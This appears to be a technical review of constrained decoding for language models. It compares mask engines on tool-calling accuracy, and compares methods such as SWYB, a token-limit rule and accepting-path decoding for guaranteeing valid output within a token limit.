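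The total effect on a run has a simple upper limit. Because masking is equivalent to redrawing forbidden tokens, a decoder with wrongly blocked tokens behaves like one with an exact mask that draws again each time it picks one of those tokens. If it never picks one, the two decoders write the same text. Hence

$$P(\text{the output changes}) \le P(\text{the exact decoder draws a wrongly blocked token}).$$

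The number of blocked tokens is a poor guide to this probability. If an engine wrongly blocks 3.4 tokens at every step, but each has a probability of one in a million, it changes at most about 0.03 per cent of outputs that are 100 tokens long. Blocking a single token with a probability of 0.9 changes up to 90 per cent of outputs. The tokenizer's alternative spellings of common words mostly have very low probabilities, while the minus sign has a high one.

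### Tool-calling accuracy

To find out whether the mask errors matter in practice, Picard's team tested three models on part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model has to choose among several tools and fill in the arguments. Of the three engines, dotjson scored highest on every model, with 84.1 per cent on Phi-4, 69.3 on Qwen3-1.7B and 80.2 on Qwen3-14B. On Qwen3-14B, the other two engines scored lower than unconstrained generation.

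| Decoder, with Qwen3-14B | Correct tool calls |
|---|---|
| dotjson | 80.2% |
| No constraint | 78.2% |
| XGrammar | 75.8% |
| llguidance | 75.3% |

Picard concludes that the mask errors lower accuracy. The results are consistent with this, but the experiment did not vary the errors alone. The team counted errors on the schemas of *JSONSchemaBench* and measured accuracy on the leaderboard's tools, whose schemas are different and usually simpler. An engine that mishandles a rare keyword may make no errors on the leaderboard's schemas. The behaviour that .txt classed as intended was also still active in the accuracy test and could have raised or lowered the scores.

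The counts do not predict the scores well either. llguidance had 16 times as many false rejections as XGrammar, yet it scored only half a point lower. XGrammar's errors were nearly all false acceptances, which, as Picard says, leave the model as free as it is without a constraint. They therefore do not explain why XGrammar scored 2.4 points below the unconstrained model. Its false rejections, though fewer, might explain the gap if they affected likely tokens, but a difference in how the team connected the engines to the model might also explain it.

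Even an exact mask can change which valid answer a model gives, as in Alpay and Senturk's two-string example, so a score below the unconstrained baseline does not prove a false rejection.

Chance may also explain some of the differences between engines' scores. Picard gives no margins of error. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score of 78 per cent would have a margin of about 2.6 points in either direction. Estimates of the differences between engines could be more precise than that because all the engines answered the same questions, but judging this would require the results for each question.

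MLC, which develops XGrammar, tested four Llama models with and without XGrammar-2 in January 2026 and reported large gains on the same leaderboard. The last two columns of the table show the number of correct calls divided by the number of calls that fit their schema, assuming that every correct call fits its schema.

| Model | Correct, no mask | Correct, XGrammar-2 | Correct among valid calls, no mask | Correct among valid calls, XGrammar-2 |
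|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.1% | 32.8% | 27.5% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.1% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 80.9% | 88.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.6% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 86.4% |

Most of the gain comes from calls that would otherwise have been malformed. Among valid calls, the share of correct ones fell for three of the four models. This does not show that the mask did harm, because the valid calls then include those that would have been malformed without it, and these may be harder cases. The results don't contradict Picard's, since a model that already writes well-formed calls has little to gain from a mask, which makes any harm easier to see. Without a constraint, Qwen3-14B got 78.2 per cent of its calls right, so at most 21.8 per cent could have been malformed. For Llama 3.1 70B the figure was 48 per cent.

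In a separate speed test, MLC also ran llguidance 1.2.0, a competitor to its own engine, in the serving program SGLang. Qwen3-0.6B produced empty outputs, and Llama 3.1 8B drifted from English into other languages. MLC did not trace the cause, which could be the masks or how SGLang used them.

Li and colleagues, who do not sell an engine, measured accuracy with PSC on 99 requests for JSON documents, counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Masking with the schema raised accuracy from 55.6 to 68.7 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B, from 28.3 to 56.6 for Gemma 3 270M, and from 64.7 to 67.7 for Qwen2.5 0.5B, a gain of only three answers. The masks helped these small models even though PSC's lexer occasionally makes false rejections. They did not run the other engines on this task because, in principle, all of them compute the same masks.

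An older dispute is about whether format constraints in general make models less accurate. Researchers at Appier claimed that they do, and Kurt's *Say What You Mean* (.txt, 2024) disputed their experiments. The same question would apply to an engine with perfect masks, because it is about imposing any format at all.

The closest to direct evidence is Nagy and colleagues' TypeScript experiment, in which fewer programs compiled with a syntax mask than without one. They attributed the drop to the narrow grammar. However, they measured whether programs compiled, not whether answers were correct, and their mask came from a hand-written grammar for a fragment of TypeScript, not from a JSON schema. A direct test would use one model, one engine and one set of questions, and run each question twice, once with the engine's normal mask and once with the wrongly blocked tokens restored.

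## Experiments on whether generation reaches a valid end

Even an exact mask does not make the model stop. A run may reach its token limit in the middle of a long answer, or because the model keeps generating white space or ever deeper nesting.

### Runs that use up the limit

In 2024, Ugare and colleagues reported that SynCode removed an average of 96.07 per cent of the syntax errors in Python and Go programs. They attributed the remaining errors to the token limit. However, a run may also continue to the limit because the mask allowed an extra closing bracket that made a valid ending impossible. The figure does not separate such runs from those that could still have ended validly, so it does not fully rule out faults in SynCode's masks.

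Varying the token limit shows its effect more directly. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) had three models each write 100 JSON documents with a limit of 120 tokens, which they call more than sufficient. They repeated the test with limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were the same at all four larger limits.

| Decoder | Parses, 120 tokens | Parses, 512 or more | Follows the schema, 120 tokens | Follows the schema, 512 or more |
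|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 96% | 98% | 89% | 90% |
| Outlines | 94% | 99% | 90% | 91% |
| SynCode | 88% | 100% | 79% | 83% |

All of SynCode's syntax errors disappeared when the limit was 512 tokens, so they almost certainly came from documents that were cut short. This agrees with Ugare and colleagues' own JSON tests, in which SynCode made no syntax errors.

Some runs also did not stop on their own at the larger limits. With Llama 3.1 8B, SynCode took 13 seconds per document at 512 tokens, and the time roughly doubled each time the limit did, reaching 114 seconds at 4,096. Many runs must have used the whole limit, yet every output parsed. Only white space can follow a complete JSON document, so if the test parsed the whole output, those runs probably produced thousands of tokens of white space. With Qwen2.5 7B, SynCode took 1.6 seconds at every limit. Collura and colleagues do not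 examine the cause. The Llama models may have given white space a higher probability than the end token, or SynCode may have blocked the particular end token they use. The comment in vLLM's code about endless white space concerns XGrammar, so the problem is probably not specific to one engine.

*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) reports a case of endless nesting. Qwen3.5-2B had to write five kinds of tree, such as a directory tree, from three prompts each, with a limit of 400 tokens. With llguidance, 12 of the 15 outputs were valid. The three failures were all on the same task, writing an expression as a tree, where the model kept opening new levels. It did the same with Asadulaev's own engine, which stopped it at a maximum depth of 64 levels. A higher limit would only have made these runs longer.

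### Counting the tokens still needed

Asadulaev's engine can prevent cut-off outputs by taking the limit into account in the mask. It first compiles the format into a finite automaton, which is possible for any format without unlimited nesting. For each state $q$, it then computes $n(q)$, the fewest tokens that lead from there to a complete text. Let $q \cdot t$ be the state after reading the token $t$ from $q$. Leaving aside forced text, which the engine also counts, the definition is

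$$n(q) = 0 \ \text{ if } q \text{ is accepting}, \qquad n(q) = \min_t \big(1 + n(q \cdot t)\big) \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Finding the fewest tokens from each state to an accepting state is a shortest-path problem in which every token has length one. The engine sets the distance to zero for accepting states and infinity for all others. It then updates each state's distance using the distances of the states it can reach with one token, and repeats this until nothing changes. This takes at most as many rounds as there are states.

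During decoding, with $r$ tokens left, the engine applies the rule

$$t \text{ is allowed} \iff 1 + n(q \cdot t) \le r.$$

It also allows the end token after a complete text. The end token does not count towards the limit.

In the toy language of `[1]` and `[11]`, the exact mask after `[` allows three tokens. The limit decides which of them remain.

| Token after `[` | New text | Further tokens needed | With one token left | With two tokens left |
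|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1]` | `[1]` | 0 | allowed | allowed |
| `1` | `[1` | 1 | blocked | allowed |
| `11` | `[11` | 1 | blocked | allowed |

With one token left, the model can only write `[1]`. With two left, both strings are still possible. If the model then writes `1`, the next mask allows `]` and `1]` but blocks `1`, because `[11` would still need a closing bracket.

Asadulaev proves that if the limit is at least $n$ for the starting state, every output is valid, whatever the model and the sampling method. The proof shows that $n(q) \le r$ throughout the run. This is true at the start by assumption. While the text is incomplete, the first token of a shortest completion passes the rule, so the mask is never empty. After any token that passes, the shortest completion needs at most $r - 1$ more tokens, and the decoder has exactly $r - 1$ left. When $r$ reaches zero, $n(q)$ is also zero,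 so the text is complete.

The theorem also states that no less restrictive mask gives this guarantee. Suppose a mask allowed `11` after `[` with one token left. A model could then generate `11`, and the output would end as `[11`. A mask that gives the guarantee for every model must therefore block every token the rule blocks. The rule makes the mask incomplete for the toy language but exact for the texts that fit within the limit.

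The rule also prevents the liveness failure caused by a missing `]` token, because $n(q)$ counts tokens from the actual vocabulary. Without that token, no token could complete `[11`, so $n$ would be infinite there and the rule would block `11` after `[` at any limit.

### What the limit does to the content

Asadulaev tested the rule with Qwen3.5-2B, which always chose its highest-scoring token, on six JSON schemas for things such as a person, a product and an event. For each schema, the length limits rose in steps of two up to the length of the model's full answer. At 72 of these limits, even the shortest valid output was too long. At the other 90, all outputs were valid with the rule, compared with 3 without it.

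The comparison confirms that the engine behaves as the theorem guarantees, but the 3 out of 90 is weak evidence of how often ordinary runs fail. The three successes without the rule occurred where the limit equalled the length of the full answer. The other 87 limits were shorter than the answer, so cutting it off was bound to leave an invalid document. The results also come from a single-author preprint that tested one small model.

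In one example, the model extracts the details of a conference. Its full answer takes 75 tokens and lists three attendees. The table shows how the content changes as the limit falls.

| Limit | Date | Place | Attendees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 tokens | `2026-11-12` | complete | three people |
| 48 tokens | `2026-11-12` | complete | one, named `Dr.` |
| 32 tokens | `2026-11-` | empty | none |
| 24 tokens | empty | empty | none |

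All four documents follow the schema, but the last three omit or damage information that the model would have written. The rule affects only the last 17 to 38 tokens of the limit in these schemas, so it does not change answers that finish earlier. It cannot recover wasted tokens, so if a model filled most of the limit with white space, the rule would make it finish with a nearly empty document.

For recursive schemas, the number of tokens still needed depends on the stack, and the engine counts bytes instead. This is safe because every byte is also a token, so a completion never needs more tokens than bytes. But it blocks some texts that would fit. For example, suppose the language is `1`, `[1]`, `[[1]]` and so on, and `]]` is a single token. If three tokens remain after `[`, they are enough to write `[`, `1` and `]]`. The engine counts one token for the new bracket and three bytes for `1]]`,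 four in total, so it blocks the bracket. In tests on four recursive tasks at 61 limits in total, this version produced 54 valid outputs, compared with 2 without it. All seven failures were at the smallest limits.

### Estimating the distance to an end

Collura and colleagues published SWYB, a decoder that handles any context-free grammar. They list an earlier decoder with a similar aim, TruncProof by Kato and Tarashima, which works for a narrower class of grammars. SWYB turns the grammar into a pushdown automaton and estimates how many tokens it takes to reach an end from each combination of state and stack, up to a chosen stack height. It calculates this estimate by adding up the fewest tokens that can spell each terminal along the route with the smallest total.

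At each step, SWYB considers only the tokens that the model ranks highest and a few others that begin something the automaton can read next. It runs these candidates through the automaton and discards those after which it estimates that finishing would take more tokens than remain. It also raises the scores of some tokens to favour progress towards an end. SWYB uses beam search, so it keeps several partial texts and returns the best complete one.

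In an example from the paper, a text consists of balanced brackets followed by `x`, and the limit is three tokens. The decoder can start with `(` because `)x` still fits. It then blocks a second `(`, because the required `))x` would no longer fit, and produces `()x`.

Collura and colleagues prove that SWYB returns only valid outputs, and that it always returns one if the estimate for the empty text is within the limit. Otherwise, it reports that it cannot guarantee a completion. One may still exist, because the estimate can be too high. In the toy language, the text `[1]` has three terminals, and the estimate is three because it counts one token for each. But the model can write the text with two tokens, `[` and `1]`. With a limit of two, Asadulaev's rule finds this solution and SWYB does not. Collura and colleagues treat a high estimate as proof that no completion fits in one passage of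 the paper, but correctly say in the limitations section that it is not proof.

In the JSON test with 120 tokens, all of SWYB's outputs parsed and followed their schemas with all three models. Much of its advantage over other decoders on schemas could come from using a grammar compiled from each schema. SynCode must have enforced a grammar wider than the schema, because its documents for Llama 3.1 8B all parsed at 512 tokens but 17 per cent of them still broke the schema. Collura and colleagues instead attribute the other decoders' lower schema scores to a lack of guidance towards an end.

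The SQL test shows how much the guarantee can reduce output quality. It used 1,034 questions about databases, and the table shows the percentage of queries that returned the right answer.

| Decoder | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 46.3% | 53.8% | 61.4% |
| SWYB with one partial text and no score changes | 26.0% | 22.1% | 22.2% |
| SWYB with four partial texts and no score changes | 50.9% | 60.4% | 61.6% |
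| SWYB with four partial texts and score changes | 51.2% | 60.9% | 62.8% |

Every SWYB query was syntactically valid. When SWYB kept only one partial text, however, accuracy fell by half or more for two of the models. Collura and colleagues explain that if all the model's preferred tokens fail the check, SWYB must take one proposed by the automaton, which may fit the grammar but not the question. Keeping four partial texts makes this less common. The unconstrained model sampled its answers without beam search, so some of SWYB's gain over it may come from the search rather than the constraint. The published SQL figures for SynCode, including the running time, are identical for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which suggests a copying error.

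SWYB also takes longer. With Llama 3.1 8B, an SQL query took 9.9 seconds instead of 0.9. Preparing the SQL grammar for up to three nested queries took 3 hours and 40 minutes, although later runs can reuse the result. Preparing a JSON schema took only about 0.3 seconds.

### Keeping a completion in hand

SWYB requires a context-free grammar, and some formats have rules that no such grammar can express. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, works with one such format, Discourse Representation Structures, a notation for the meaning of sentences. An entry such as `Patient +2` refers to a concept two places further on, so the text cannot end until that concept exists. The amount the model still has to write depends on all such open references.

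Zhang's method, accepting-path decoding, does not compute the shortest completion. It keeps one completion that it has already checked and that fits within the limit. At each step, it does the following:

1. It goes through the tokens that the model prefers to the next token of the stored completion, starting with the highest-ranked.
2. For each one, a search procedure proposes a way to finish the text, and the decoder checks the proposal by running it through the automaton.
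3. If a proposal is valid and fits within the remaining tokens, the decoder writes the preferred token and stores the new completion.
4. If no proposal passes, it writes the next token of the old completion and keeps the rest.

Suppose the toy decoder has written `[`, has two tokens left and has stored the completion `1]`. The model prefers `11`. If the search proposes `]` to follow it, the decoder writes `11` and stores `]`. If the search misses `]` and finds nothing for any other preferred token, the decoder writes the stored `1]`. The output is valid either way. A poor search can block tokens the model could have used, but it cannot leave the decoder stuck.

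Zhang tested the method on 1,132 sentences with a fine-tuned model of 0.8 billion parameters. The 68-token limit was long enough for about 90 per cent of the reference answers, and the 78-token limit for about 95 per cent. The scores measure agreement with the reference on a scale of 0 to 100, and an invalid output scores zero.

| Decoder | Valid, 68 tokens | Score, 68 tokens | Valid, 78 tokens | Score, 78 tokens |
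|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask that ignores the limit | 93.5% | 86.3 | 96.8% | 89.3 |
| New completion required at every step | 99.9% | 91.3 | 99.8% | 91.6 |
| Accepting-path decoding | 100% | 91.3 | 100% | 91.7 |
| Mask, then cut back and complete | 100% | 91.3 | 100% | 91.7 |

The gain over the ordinary mask comes entirely from the 74 and 36 outputs that the mask left unfinished. With a limit of 320 tokens, the two methods scored almost the same, 91.9 and 92.0. The last method in the table performs as well as accepting-path decoding. It lets the model write freely under the mask, then removes tokens from the end until a completion fits. This is a reasonable choice if nobody reads the output before it is finished. Accepting-path decoding has an advantage in applications that display or use each token immediately, because they cannot take tokens back.

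To test what the stored completion contributes, Zhang withheld some of the search results at the 68-token limit. With half of them missing, the decoder that needs a new completion at every step finished only 572 of the 1,132 outputs, while accepting-path decoding finished all of them. An output that ends validly can still be poor, however. In a similar test on AMR, another notation for sentence meaning, scores fell sharply because the decoder had to follow old completions and end its outputs too early.

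For AMR, stopping the model eight tokens before the limit and then closing whatever was open gave a valid result for every sentence. This simpler method was nearly as good as accepting-path decoding, scoring within 0.06 points of it. Unfinished AMR texts mostly need closing brackets, but the first notation can need up to 40 tokens to finish, so a fixed reserve is too small for some texts or wastes space in others. JSON schemas with many required fields have the same problem, since a text cannot end before all those fields appear.

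Zhang's study, also by a single author, covers only decoding that takes the highest-ranked permitted token. Zhang counts an output as valid if the study's own automaton accepts it, but an independent checker rejected some outputs, mostly because of the form of individual words. The study doesn't compare the method with SWYB or Asadulaev's rule on the same task, so the figures don't show which works best. The methods differ in what they may block.

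| Method | How it knows that an end fits | Tokens it may block although an end fits |
|---|---|---|
| Asadulaev's rule, no recursion | Exact number of tokens needed | None |
| Asadulaev's rule, recursive schemas | Number of bytes needed | Those that need a later token of several bytes to finish in time |
| SWYB | Estimated number of tokens | Those outside its candidate list or with too high an estimate |
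| Accepting-path decoding | One checked completion | Those for which its search finds no completion |

### When the engine stops before the model does

None of these methods helps if the engine stops. For example, llguidance's limits on parser work can stop it while the text still has valid continuations. The server then needs a rule for what to do next, because an empty mask would make the softmax divide zero by zero.

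According to a comment in vLLM's code, vLLM receives a mask that allows only the end token if llguidance has stopped or is in an error state. The model must then choose that token, so the output ends there, whether or not it is complete. vLLM logs the error as a warning. Once llguidance has stopped, the function that normally passes new tokens to it returns success without passing them. Unless another part of the code adds an error to the user's reply, the output looks as if the model had finished normally.

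Allowing the end token when the text is incomplete is a false acceptance, because an invalid output then counts as finished. In Li and colleagues' tests, an error stopped llguidance on Go programs. In vLLM, the same error could end generation normally with only part of the program written.

Ending the run frees the GPU for other requests and preserves the text written so far, which a person may still find useful. Continuing without a mask would not prevent invalid output. Truncated JSON objects are also easy to detect, because an object without its closing brace does not parse.

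In other formats, output that is cut short can still be valid. Suppose a model is writing the SQL command `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7` and the engine stops after `orders`. The shortened command is valid, and it deletes every order. Even an exact mask would allow the end token there, so checking the syntax afterwards would not reveal the problem. The server should therefore end the run and return an error with the partial text, so that the application can avoid executing it. Asadulaev's engine reports an explicit error when it has no permitted token left.

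An output shortened by a token-limit rule needs a similar warning. A schema check would reject a record cut off in the middle of the attendee's name, but it accepts the conference record with an attendee called `Dr.`. The decoder can detect such cases by checking whether it blocked a token only because too few tokens remained.
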